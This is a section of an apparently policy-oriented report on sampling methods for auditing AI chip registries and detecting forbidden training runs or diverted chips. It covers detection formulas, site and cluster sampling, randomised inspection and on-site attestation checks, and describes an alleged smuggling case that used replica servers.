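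### Shavit's equation for a forbidden training run

The best-known sampling formula for AI chips, Shavit's, was designed to detect forbidden training runs rather than diverted chips. Inspectors would look for a chip that took part in such a run, even if it never left its declared rack. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would save a copy, or snapshot, of the model's weights at random moments. The chip would keep a short digital fingerprint of each snapshot. An inspector who found a fingerprint could demand the records of the training run behind it and test whether they were genuine.

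The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm/T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect per monitoring period | The result |
| p | Detection probability | 90% |
| H | Size of the training run | 3.14 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 for an H100 |
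| T | Length of the run in days | Almost cancels out of the yearly total |
| C | Chips the owner has | 1,000 to 10 million |
| f | Snapshots a chip saves per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Monitoring period in days | 30 |

As in the previous section's conversion, H/(a × T) is the smallest number of chips that can finish the run, so it equals M. Dividing it by C gives M/N, the share of the owner's chips that took part.

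The bracket with the exponential accounts for the possibility that a chip saves no snapshots between checks. A chip that saves one every ten days on average has a chance of e^(−3), or 5%, of saving none in 30 days. The remaining 95% is the chance that an inspector who picks a chip used in the run will find evidence on it. The last factor, Tm/T, spreads the checks over the whole run. A year-long run spans about 12 monthly rounds, so each round needs only a twelfth of the checks.

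Shavit's table gives the yearly number of checks for owners with different stocks of H100s. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind described in 2022.

| Model | H100s to train it in a year | Checks if owner has 1,000 | Checks if owner has 100,000 | Checks if owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
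| PaLM | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion parameters | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected, 10 trillion parameters | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year. In each row, the number of checks is a nearly constant share of the stock. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 would require inspecting about a quarter of all chips every year, but 58 checks would be enough to catch the largest run, even among 10 million chips.

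These figures hold only for runs of at least 2H operations, the smallest for which Shavit guarantees detection. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped before breaking the limit, so the evidence comes from the second half of the run. To catch every run above 10^25 FLOP, an inspectorate would have to put half that figure into the equation and make about twice as many checks.

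Shavit also estimates how many checks would be needed worldwide several years ahead. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. This requires about 232,000 checks a year, three times the 77,200 in the table, because a cheater needs only a third as many chips when each is three times as fast.

An audit of the invented registry needs only 2,300 checks for the same number of chips and the same detection probability. Almost all of the hundredfold difference comes from the goal quantity, which is 10,000 chips for the registry. Shavit's training run, spread over a year, would need only about 105 of the faster chips. With M set to 105, the simple ratio gives about 220,000 checks, or 232,000 after allowing for chips without a snapshot. At 40% utilisation instead of Shavit's 100%, the cheater would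 need two and a half times as many chips, so about 93,000 checks would be enough.

A location audit and a snapshot audit can overlap. Shavit's inspectors begin by confirming that the serial number matches the chip they asked for, so an owner who has sold the chip would fail at that point. But a location audit would pass a chip that is in the right place even if it has just helped train a forbidden model, and would catch a diverted chip that never trained anything. An inspectorate that only wants to know where chips are can skip the snapshots and doesn't need chips with special firmware.

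### Baker's simpler formula

Baker drops the snapshots and gives the number of checks per year as

F × log(1 − p)/log(1 − M/N),

where F is the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the whole exercise. His formula allows the same chip to come up twice, so it slightly overstates the work. For 10,000 missing chips among 10 million and one round a year it gives 2,302, one fewer than the IAEA formula after rounding. Shavit's equation turns into almost the same expression when nearly every guilty chip has a snapshot.

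Baker used the formula to test whether inspections could keep up with a much larger industry. He assumed 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately extreme number, and a violation that required 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90% detection probability, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year to catch the smaller violation and 58,000 to catch the larger. Shavit's 232,000 lies between these figures even though his stock is 250 times smaller, because he is trying to detect a violation involving about a hundredth as many chips as Baker's smaller one.

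With Baker's F set to 1, the audit has a 90% chance of detecting the diversion at some point in the year, which may be far too late. To have the same chance of detecting it within a month, the inspectorate needs the full 2,300 checks every month, or about 27,600 a year for the invented registry.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose inspectors check 2,300 chips from the hypothetical registry and find every one. If 10,000 chips were missing, a sample of this size would still have a one in ten chance of including none of them.

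Inspectors can also calculate how many chips could be missing before a clean result became implausible. If the share missing is x, the chance of 2,300 clean checks is about (1 − x)^2300. This falls to 5% when x is 0.13%, or about 13,000 chips (illustrative arithmetic). Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of the share, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Lowering the limit tenfold, to 1,300 chips, would take about ten times as many clean checks, or 23,000.

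*A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, a technical report in the US Department of Energy's archive, covers the same inference for small and large lots. It tabulates 1 − b^(1/M), the share of a lot to check, for M up to 11,000. An inspectorate could now calculate these values in a spreadsheet.

The limit does not mean there is a 95% chance that fewer than 13,000 chips are missing. That chance depends on what the inspectorate believed beforehand. Suppose intelligence reports had suggested a 50% chance that someone had diverted 10,000 chips, and otherwise none were missing. After a clean sample with a 90% detection probability, the chance of a diversion would fall to

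(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the inspectorate had started with a suspicion of 10%, the clean sample would reduce it to about 1%. The same result should reassure the inspectorate much less about an owner it already had good reason to distrust.

If inspectors find one discrepancy in 2,300 checks, the 95% upper limit on missing chips rises to about 21,000. Under the IAEA formula, any discrepancy counts as a detection, which Krieger and Burr call "zero-acceptance" sampling. But some discrepancies in a real registry would be clerical errors, and 10,000 of those would be as likely to trigger a detection as 10,000 stolen chips. Someone therefore has to trace each discrepancy before the inspectorate accuses anyone.

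### Repeating the draw

If chips stay missing, each round of sampling is another chance to detect the diversion. If one round has a 90% chance of finding it, two independent rounds have a 99% chance and three have 99.9%. Repetition is especially useful against diversions well below the goal quantity. In the invented registry, when 1,000 chips are missing, one round of 2,300 checks has a 21% chance of detecting the diversion. The chance rises to 68% after five rounds and 90% after ten (illustrative arithmetic).

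For a given number of missing chips, the chance of detection depends on the total number of checks made while they are missing. An inspectorate could therefore split 2,300 annual checks into monthly rounds of 192 and still have a 90% chance of detecting that 10,000 chips were missing all year. Each round would have about a 17% chance of detecting the loss, and the chance of detecting it by the end of the third month would be about 44%. With a single audit in December, the inspectorate could not detect the loss until that month.

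Monthly or quarterly rounds are less likely than a single year-end round to catch an owner who removes chips gradually. Suppose he removes 2,500 at the start of each quarter, and inspectors make a quarter of their checks at the end of each. Fewer chips are missing during the early checks, so the inspectors have a 76% chance of catching him by the end of the year. They would have a 90% chance if they made all the checks at the end of December. I still expect most inspectorates to prefer frequent rounds, because the missing chips can do a lot of computing before December.

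Inspectors should draw each round's sample from the whole registry, including chips that have already passed. If they excluded those chips, the owner would know which ones he could safely sell.

Repeated inspections also limit how much a cheater gains by training slowly, since a run on half as many chips takes twice as long and goes through twice as many rounds of inspection. Suppose a run uses a fifth of the owner's chips and inspectors make enough checks for a 90% chance of detection. By Shavit's formula, an extremely long run on very few chips would lower that chance only to about 87%. The cheater gains even less when the original share is smaller, as in most of his examples.

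Shavit also considered the opposite trick, in which a cheater spreads the work over more chips for a shorter time, hoping that many of them will finish without saving a snapshot. This doesn't help, because the total chip-time and the expected number of snapshots stay the same, and the snapshots are spread over more chips that an inspector could pick.

### What the formula implies for chips already smuggled

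Past smuggling to China gives some idea of the scale that real audits would face. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of roughly 22 million.

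If 3% of the entries in a registry were false, the chance that a random check found a sound one would be 97%. The number of checks needed for a 90% chance of hitting at least one false entry is then

log(0.1)/log(0.97) ≈ 76.

With the same world stock, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval would need about 174 checks and the upper end about 31.

A sample as small as 76 chips depends on conditions that no inspectorate can meet today. The registry would have to list every AI chip in the world, including those sold before the registry existed, and list each smuggled chip at a declared address other than its real location. Inspectors would need access to every address in every country, and their test would have to detect every missing chip, even one replaced by a convincing fake. Because the 3% is a share of computing capacity, they would also have to draw chips in proportion to capacity, so that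 a chip worth two H100-equivalents was twice as likely to be drawn as an H100. In Epoch AI's model, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 466,000 chips, so giving every chip an equal chance of selection could change the odds of detection.

Even under these conditions, a hit would show only that one chip was not at its registered location. It would not show whether the chip was in China or where the rest of the 660,000 H100-equivalents had gone. Investigators would have to trace the chip's paperwork to its buyer. This can be very useful when the smugglers are repeat offenders because, as Epoch AI points out, catching one can reveal his earlier shipments.

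A single large owner can be easier to test. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. If those numbers were right and the import list had served as a registry, about 37% of its entries would have been false, and five random checks would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI thinks anywhere from zero to 50,000 of the chips could have gone to China.

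Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways, using a computer simulation that drew random values for each uncertain number. One started with chips leaving lawful supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 described nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

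The other estimate started from dealers inside China. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 of them in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers imported without a dealer, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on indictments because indictments contain specific quantities. The estimates aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both.

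The share of smuggling already uncovered is the largest source of uncertainty in the first route. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80% in the main text, with a median of 25%, but gives a range of 10% to 60% in a note to the same report. It based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have uncovered only 10% of the smuggling, the known cases imply a total eight times as large as if they have uncovered 80%.

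A random sample could replace this guess with a measurement, because it would detect smuggling that no prosecutor or journalist had heard of. Under the same ideal conditions, if 3% of the world's computing capacity were missing, 2,300 checks would find about 69 chips missing. The 95% interval for the missing share would be roughly 2.3% to 3.7%, or 500,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents (illustrative arithmetic).

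## Spreading the checks over sites, owners and states

A simple random sample of 2,300 chips from the invented registry would send inspectors to about 900 of its 1,000 sites, usually to check two or three chips at each (this and later figures for the registry are illustrative). Visiting 100 sites and checking 23 chips at each would involve the same number of checks and far less travel, but it would miss some kinds of diversion nine times out of ten.

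### Why visits matter more than chips

Suppose an owner has emptied one site and left the other 999 alone. Inspectors who visit 100 random sites have a 10% chance of going to the empty one. It makes no difference whether they check 23 chips at each site or all 10,000, because nothing is missing from the other sites. If 10 chips are missing from every site instead, each check has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a missing chip, so 23 checks at each of 100 sites have a 90% chance of detecting the loss.

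Drawing sites first and then chips within them is two-stage sampling. Let S be the number of sites, m the number that inspectors visit and c the number of chips they check at each. If k sites have each lost the same share x of their chips, a visit to one of them exposes the loss with a chance of

d = 1 − (1 − x)^c,

and the detection probability for the whole audit is about

1 − (1 − (m/S) × d)^k.

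Checking more chips per site can raise d to at most 1. Once d reaches 1, only more visits help. The table compares three plans for catching a diversion of 10,000 chips.

| Where the chips are missing | 23 chips at each of 100 sites | Every chip at 100 sites | 2,300 chips drawn from the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the chips at 1 site | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Half the chips at 2 sites | 19% | 19% | 90% |
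| A tenth of the chips at 10 sites | 62% | 65% | 90% |
| 1% of the chips at 100 sites | 88% | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1% of the chips at all 1,000 sites | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The middle plan takes a million checks, yet it is less likely to detect the first three diversions than 2,300 checks drawn from the whole list. A cheater who knew that inspectors would visit only 100 sites would empty one site, so the audit's real detection probability is 10%. Raising it to 90% requires visiting 900 sites, about as many as the simple random sample already reaches.

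Repeating the smaller tour helps if the chips stay missing. If inspectors draw a new sample of 100 sites every month, they have a 72% chance of visiting the empty site within a year, but they need 22 months for a 90% chance.

An inspectorate could also make fewer visits if other evidence ruled out the most concentrated diversions. Suppose electricity records reliably showed when a site had lost more than a tenth of its chips. A cheater would then have to spread the diversion over at least ten sites, and 23 checks at each of 230 sites would have a 90% chance of detecting it. That is about 5,300 checks instead of 2,300, but only a quarter as many visits. The saving depends on the electricity records being reliable, and an owner might hide the loss by running other equipment in place of the missing chips.

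### Chips that go missing together

The same problem occurs inside a building, because AI chips sit in servers of eight. An inspector who opens a server can check all eight chips, so 288 servers would supply about 2,300 checks. If 10,000 chips were missing, each from a different server, these checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the owner had instead removed 1,250 whole servers, the chance would be only 25%, because checking eight chips that always disappear together reveals little more than checking one. Checking a single chip in each of 2,300 servers gives a 90% chance in both cases.

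Plant-health inspectors have dealt with clustering for years, since pests often gather in a few boxes of a shipment. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), describes cluster sampling, in which inspectors pick whole boxes and examine everything inside. *Risk Based Sampling*, a fuller manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), also describes this method.

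Some border agencies inspect 600 units per shipment, which gives a 95% chance of detecting an infestation of 0.5% if the infested units are scattered at random. For clustered pests, both documents give a formula for the chance of missing the infestation:

(1 + c × θ)^(−m × f/θ).

Here m is the number of boxes, c the number of units in each, f the infested share and θ (theta) a measure of clustering that is close to zero when the pests are scattered. NAPPO cites field estimates of θ for a tobacco virus that range from 0.0056 to 0.123. With 20 boxes of 30 units, the chance of detection is 94% at the lower value but about 72% at the higher one. Inspectors would need 48 boxes to reach 95% at the higher value.

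IPPC calls the effect of clustering "small in most cases", which fits the lower value. But an owner who sells whole servers produces much stronger clustering than a virus does, and he can choose the pattern that suits him. NAPPO's simulations suggest that inspectors need records of more than 30 or 40 shipments to estimate clustering well, but even if they had perfect records of past chip thefts, the next thief could choose a different pattern. A chip inspectorate should therefore assume the worst case and follow NAPPO's manual by picking clusters at random and taking one unit from each, which makes the ordinary sample size enough.

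### Dividing the checks among strata

A registry will contain several generations of chips at sites of very different sizes. Inspectors can divide the registry into groups, or strata, and draw a separate sample from each, which guarantees that no group goes unchecked by chance. For plant inspections, the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) recommends stratified sampling when inspectors know something about where pests are likely to be.

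The simplest way to divide the checks is in proportion to size. In NAPPO's example, a shipment has 20,000 units from one supplier and 40,000 from another, and inspectors who want assurance about the whole shipment split their 600 checks into 200 and 400. If they find a pest in the first supplier's goods, they must treat both suppliers' goods, even if the second supplier's 400 checks were clean, because clearing the suppliers separately would take 600 checks for each.

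When chips differ in computing power, the checks should be divided differently. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty derive the rule in a chapter of *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation* (2009), a course book from the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA). If every check takes the same effort and the sample is a small part of the stock, the number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to the most a cheater could take from it. For a chip registry, that maximum is the stratum's total computing capacity.

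Suppose instead that the registry has 8 million H100s and 2 million newer chips that each count as four H100-equivalents. Each stratum then holds 8 million H100-equivalents and should get half of the checks. To divert 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cheater needs 10,000 of the older chips but only 2,500 of the newer ones. The IAEA formula gives about 1,840 checks per stratum for a 90% detection probability. If inspectors split the same total in proportion to the number of chips, the newer ones would get only a fifth of the checks, and the probability of detecting a cheater who took only newer chips would be 60%.

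If each stratum gets half of the checks, he gains nothing by taking chips from both. If he takes half of his H100-equivalents from each, the chance that a given stratum's sample misses him is √0.1, or about 32%. The chance that both samples miss him is 0.32 × 0.32, which is again about 10%.

Inspectors can visit a smaller share of small sites than of large ones. A cheater who wants 10,000 chips can get them by emptying one large site, but he would have to empty 20 sites that hold 500 each. If there are 2,000 such small sites, inspectors who visit 218 of them, or about one in nine, have a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20. To have the same chance of including the one emptied large site, they would have to visit nine large sites in ten. Inspectors don't have to calculate these shares separately if they draw chips from the list, because large sites have more entries and come up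 more often.

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem, because a state could combine small amounts from several strata to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors usually plan the sample for each stratum as if the state would take the whole quantity from it. Bevill and colleagues calculated the effect of this assumption at the plant described earlier, which has strata for depleted and natural uranium as well as its 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. Taking the whole quantity from natural uranium, the weakest single stratum, had a 13.2% chance of being detected. The best plan for a cheater was to take 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched stratum and 20% from the depleted one, which had an 11.2% chance of being detected.

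The combination works because the cheater can get 80% of a significant quantity from a single cylinder of enriched uranium, but would need at least two to get all of it. The cheater can take the rest from the depleted cylinders, where inspectors are unlikely to notice a small loss. In a second example, with four strata of plutonium, inspectors had at least a 90.8% chance of detecting a diversion from any one stratum, but only an 84.6% chance of detecting the worst combination.

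Because chips are small and numerous, a cheater who splits a diversion among strata faces almost exactly a weighted mix of their detection risks, so he can't do noticeably better than by taking every chip from the weakest stratum. An inspectorate can therefore add strata without noticeably helping a cheater, as long as every stratum has the same detection probability for the same loss.

Annadevula and Aghara (2022) later extended these calculations from single strata to whole facilities in *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability*. A related simulation, in *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion*, estimates the detection probability inspectors achieved in each stratum for diversions from zero to two significant quantities. Estimates for a range of diversion sizes are more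 informative than a single percentage. With 2,300 checks of the invented registry, for example, the detection probability would be 68% for 5,000 missing chips and 99% for 20,000.

### Testing every state for the same loss

An international inspectorate would probably have to report on each state, as the IAEA does, and not only on the world as a whole. This need not cost much more if it tests every state for the same number of missing chips. A state with N₁ registered chips needs about 2.3 × N₁/M checks for a 90% detection probability, a second state needs 2.3 × N₂/M, and so on. The total is

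2.3 × (N₁ + N₂ + …)/M = 2.3 × N/M,

which is the size of a single global sample. If ten states share the invented registry equally, each has 1 million chips and needs about 230 checks. The ten national audits add up to 2,300.

Testing each state for the loss of 0.1% of its own chips would take ten times as many checks, since each state would need 2,300. Without separate tests, a state with 5,000 chips would get only one check. That would provide almost no evidence about the state, but the state couldn't divert 10,000 chips by itself.

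States that cooperate can exploit this arrangement. Suppose the ten states agree to divert 1,000 chips each and pool them. In each state, one chip in a thousand is now missing, and the chance that 230 checks find at least one is

1 − 0.999^230 ≈ 21%.

The chance that all ten escape is 0.79^10, or about 10%, so the inspectorate has about a 90% chance of catching at least one. On average it catches two. But each government may care mainly about its own risk. By the deterrence condition given earlier, a 21% chance of detection deters a state only if its gain is less than about a quarter of its loss from being caught. At 90%, the limit would be nine times the loss.

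The inspectorate could restore a 90% chance of catching each state by making 2,300 checks in every one, or 23,000 in total. It could save checks by making the extra ones only after confirming a diversion somewhere. If a confirmed case in one state led to 2,300 new checks in each of the others, every member of the group would face about an 83% chance of being caught. Plant inspectors use a similar rule, under which one infested lot condemns the whole shipment, but here the other states would get more inspections instead of a penalty. The new checks would have to happen quickly, before the other nine states could recover their chips.

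The same reasoning applies to companies that supply the same broker, though they may not know about each other. Records of who bought the chips would then help inspectors decide where to look next.

### Inspecting an opponent who knows the rules

Avenhaus and Canty distinguish inspection from ordinary quality control because inspection involves a conflict. Manufacturing defects occur regardless of how the goods will be checked, but a cheater can study the inspection plan before deciding where to take chips from. Avenhaus and Canty therefore treat inspection as a game in which the inspector tries to maximise the detection probability and the cheater tries to minimise it. The inspector looks for the plan that gives the highest detection probability when the cheater responds as well as he can.

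A small example shows why that plan has to be random. An owner has two sites, A and B, and inspectors can visit only one of them. Site A is tidy, so a visit there would have a 90% chance of exposing a diversion at that site. Site B is cramped, so inspectors would get through fewer checks and the chance would be only 60%. If they always visit the same site, the owner will take chips from the other and never be caught.

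Now let q be the chance that they visit A. An owner who cheats at A is caught with a chance of 0.9 × q, and one who cheats at B with a chance of 0.6 × (1 − q). He will pick whichever is lower, so the inspectors do best when the two are equal:

0.9 × q = 0.6 × (1 − q), which gives q = 0.4.

The inspectors should visit A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, which gives them a 36% chance of catching the owner wherever he cheats. If they chose by coin toss, he would face a 45% risk of being caught at A but only 30% at B. They need to visit B more often, even though a visit there is less likely to detect cheating, because otherwise the owner would always cheat there. The owner's best plan is to cheat at A with a 40% chance and at B with a 60% chance, which stops the inspectors from doing better than 36%.

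The inspectors could publish these odds without losing anything, as long as they keep the result of each draw secret.

With 1,000 identical sites and 100 visits, the solution is to give every site the same 10% chance of a visit. No other choice could guarantee a higher chance of detection, because an owner who emptied a site at random would escape any list of 100 sites nine times out of ten. Avenhaus and Canty's chapter for ESARDA reaches a similar result for single chips that take equal effort to check. The inspector and the owner should both treat all the classes as one large stock, which supports drawing chips at random from the whole registry.

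These solutions assume a cheater who understands the odds and cares only about avoiding detection. A real cheater may prefer a particular site because the manager there is corrupt or the buyer is nearby. The guarantee still holds in that case, but inspectors who knew about the manager could improve on it.

### When to follow a lead

Suppose inspectors can visit 300 of the 1,000 sites, and intelligence has marked 100 of them as suspicious. If they ignore the intelligence and draw 300 sites at random, they have a 30% chance of reaching a site that someone has emptied. If they visit all 100 suspicious sites and draw the other 200 at random from the remaining 900, their chance depends on how good the intelligence is. When there is a 60% chance that the emptied site is on the suspicious list, they reach it with a chance of

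0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (200/900) ≈ 69%.

Targeting is better than a purely random draw whenever the list has more than a 10% chance of containing the emptied site. This standard is low, since a list of 100 sites chosen at random would have a 10% chance. But a cheater who learns how the inspectorate makes its list can use a site that isn't on it, which reduces his risk of being caught to 22%, from 30% under the random draw.

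In this example, the inspectorate lowers its guaranteed chance of detection by eight percentage points but could more than double its actual chance. That seems a good trade if the leads come from informants or shipping records, which a cheater can't easily predict. It would be a worse trade if the leads came from a published formula based on, say, a company's country or age, because a cheater could set up a company that the formula rated as low-risk. And if inspectors made all 300 visits to suspicious sites, they would have no chance of catching anyone elsewhere.

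IPPC warns that inspectors who pick the most suspicious items by judgement can't use the results to estimate how much of a shipment is infested. Chip auditors can still estimate the share of chips missing if they give suspicious sites a higher but known chance of selection, then give less weight to results from the sites they were more likely to visit.

Some agencies also inspect companies with good records less often. NAPPO describes an Australian scheme in which importers with enough clean inspections have only 10% to 50% of their later shipments checked. One failure puts them back at 100% until they qualify again. In Mexico, a similar plan for importers with at least three years of clean results would have saved about half of the inspection costs in 2013, according to an analysis in the same manual.

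Such schemes are riskier for chips. Most of them assume that one shipment's quality is unrelated to the next, but a chip owner could behave perfectly for three years to earn lighter inspections. At the 10% rate, he could then make one large diversion with at least a 90% chance of escaping detection in that round. A chip inspectorate could reward good owners in other ways, perhaps with shorter visits or faster licences, while keeping a minimum chance of selection for everyone.

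### Unpredictable dates and a draw both sides can check

Baker recommends that inspections often take place at random times and with little notice. Under a fixed rotation in which every site gets one visit a year, an owner who has just been inspected knows that nobody will come back until the next cycle. If that is many months away, he could lend his chips to a 90-day training run with no risk of an inspection. If inspectors instead draw a twelfth of the sites at random from the full list each month, he faces about a 23% chance of a visit during those 90 days. However, about 35% of sites will go a whole year without a visit.

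Inspectors should also keep their choice of chips secret for as long as possible. They can announce a site when they arrive at the gate, but should name the individual chips only once the inspectors are inside and someone is watching the exits.

Owners and governments may suspect that a "random" visit is really harassment or spying, and other states may suspect that the inspectorate is sparing a friend. A draw that both sides can check would answer both complaints. It could work like this:

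1. The inspectorate and the owner agree on a numbered list of sites and freeze it, so that nobody can change an entry after the draw.
2. The inspectorate picks a long secret number at random and gives the owner a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, but would expose any later change to it.
3. The owner picks a number and sends it to the inspectorate.
4. The inspectorate adds the two numbers and divides the total by the number of sites. The remainder determines which site to visit.
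5. When the inspectors arrive, they disclose the secret number and the owner repeats the calculation.

The inspectorate has to commit to its number before it sees the owner's, so it can't steer the result, and the owner can't predict the result because he doesn't know the inspectorate's number until the visit begins. The inspectorate could still cheat by abandoning a draw it didn't like. To prevent this, the two sides should agree on the number of draws in advance, and the inspectorate should disclose all of its secret numbers at the end of the year. The same procedure can select chips once the inspectors are inside, when the result no longer needs to be secret.

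### Chips on the move

An owner with several sites might try to show inspectors the same chips twice. Suppose he has two sites with 10,000 registered chips each but has sold half of the total. If inspectors visit one site on Monday and the other on Thursday, he can drive the remaining 10,000 chips from the first to the second. He would have to give them false identifiers at the second site, since the registry lists different ones there. If inspectors arrive at both sites on the same morning, he doesn't have enough chips to fill both.

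Inspectors should therefore visit all of an owner's selected sites at the same time, or at least those close enough for a truck to travel between them. If they don't have enough staff, they could put tamper-evident seals on the servers they have checked and leave the seals on until they finish at the other sites. Nuclear inspectors use seals similarly, on both verified material and material awaiting verification, as another chapter in the ESARDA book explains.

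An operator whose chip is missing can claim that it left for another site yesterday, and this will often be plausible if the warehouse really does ship chips every day. Baker suggests requiring data centres and storage facilities to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving them and sending them on. He compares this to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which plant operators record movements of material in a form they can't alter later and keep the material available in case of a surprise inspection.

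A longer holding period gives inspectors more time to catch the chips in one place. If a warehouse has a one in thirty chance of a visit on any day, chips that stay for two days have about a 7% chance of being there when inspectors come. With a two-week minimum, the chance rises to 38%. But at the price used earlier, 10,000 chips cost about $310 million, so at 10% annual interest, two weeks of waiting would cost the owner about $1.2 million, not counting the lost computing time.

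The rule would also need a limit on time in transit, like the one in Baker's hypothetical treaty. Without one, an owner could avoid the holding period by listing missing chips as permanently in transit. Chips still in transit after the deadline should count as missing until someone finds them.

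## Testing whether a selected chip is really there

All the sample sizes so far assume that inspectors notice whenever a selected chip is missing. A cheater can hide the absence by putting a convincing substitute in the chip's place, and US prosecutors allege that a group of smugglers has already tried this on government inspectors.

### The replicas in the Super Micro case

In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced charges against two Super Micro employees and an outside broker for allegedly conspiring to send servers with controlled Nvidia chips to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). These are allegations, and the three men are presumed innocent. Super Micro is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

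The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the end user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. To deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the servers should have been. They allegedly reused some for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Before the inspectors came, one defendant and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

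The indictment also mentions false leases and a "friendly" auditor, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

An inspector who only reads stickers will pass any replica with the right sticker, however many servers they check. Trying to switch on a replica would expose it. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, trying to switch on four chosen at random would give a 94% chance of finding at least one.

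### Checking one chip on site

Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to have the inventory list, the rack map and the names of the owner's representatives before they arrive. Asking for these just before a visit would warn the owner, so the inspectorate should keep them on file and up to date. A check could then go as follows.

1. Inspectors compare the representatives' credentials with the names on file. They then name the selected chip by its registry identifier and note the time.
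2. The owner looks up the chip's rack, server and slot, and inspectors go there with him. They compare the position with the rack map.
3. Inspectors read the serial number on the server's label and ask the server for the identifiers of the chips inside. Both should match the registry.
4. They run a short calculation on the selected chip and watch its power use rise.
5. They send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it. This is cryptographic attestation.
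6. They switch the server off, open it and look for tampering, such as lifted labels, broken seals or extra circuit boards.
7. They photograph the chip with the time and place, save the signed answer and record the result. A chip that they couldn't test needs its own category, because counting it as present would give the owner an easy way out.

Testing a boxed server in a warehouse requires a test bench with enough power and cooling to start it. Owners may find this a nuisance, but without it a warehouse would be an ideal place to pass off replicas as real servers.

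For the reverse check, from the racks to the registry, inspectors first walk through the hall to confirm that the rack map is complete, then draw random positions from it. A chip at one of these positions may have no registry entry, or its entry may give another site, which suggests that the owner has borrowed it for the day. Two chips may also show the same identifier. In the earlier example of a hall with 10,000 registered and 2,000 unregistered chips, 13 random positions would have a 90% chance of including an unregistered chip.

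### What attestation proves

Nvidia describes how attestation works in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia. A remote Nvidia service checks the signature, compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The right chip could therefore fail because it has the wrong firmware, so inspectors need to distinguish that from a failure caused by the wrong chip.

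Fleet Intelligence attests only Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but the older H100 is also capable of attestation. Intel lists it among the chips its own attestation service supports.

A signed answer proves that a chip with the right key received the question, but not that the chip is in the server in front of the inspector. A replica with a small computer inside could forward the question over the internet to the real chip in another country and return a valid answer. Inspectors should therefore disconnect the server from the network, connect their own laptop and check the signature themselves. They should also look for hidden radios in step 6.

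A cheater could also copy the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. A government might pay for this to hide 10,000 chips, though it seems far-fetched for a few dozen.

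Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. Before sale, the inspectorate would record each chip's results for many random starting numbers. It would then use a different one of those numbers for each check so that a cheater can't replay an old answer.

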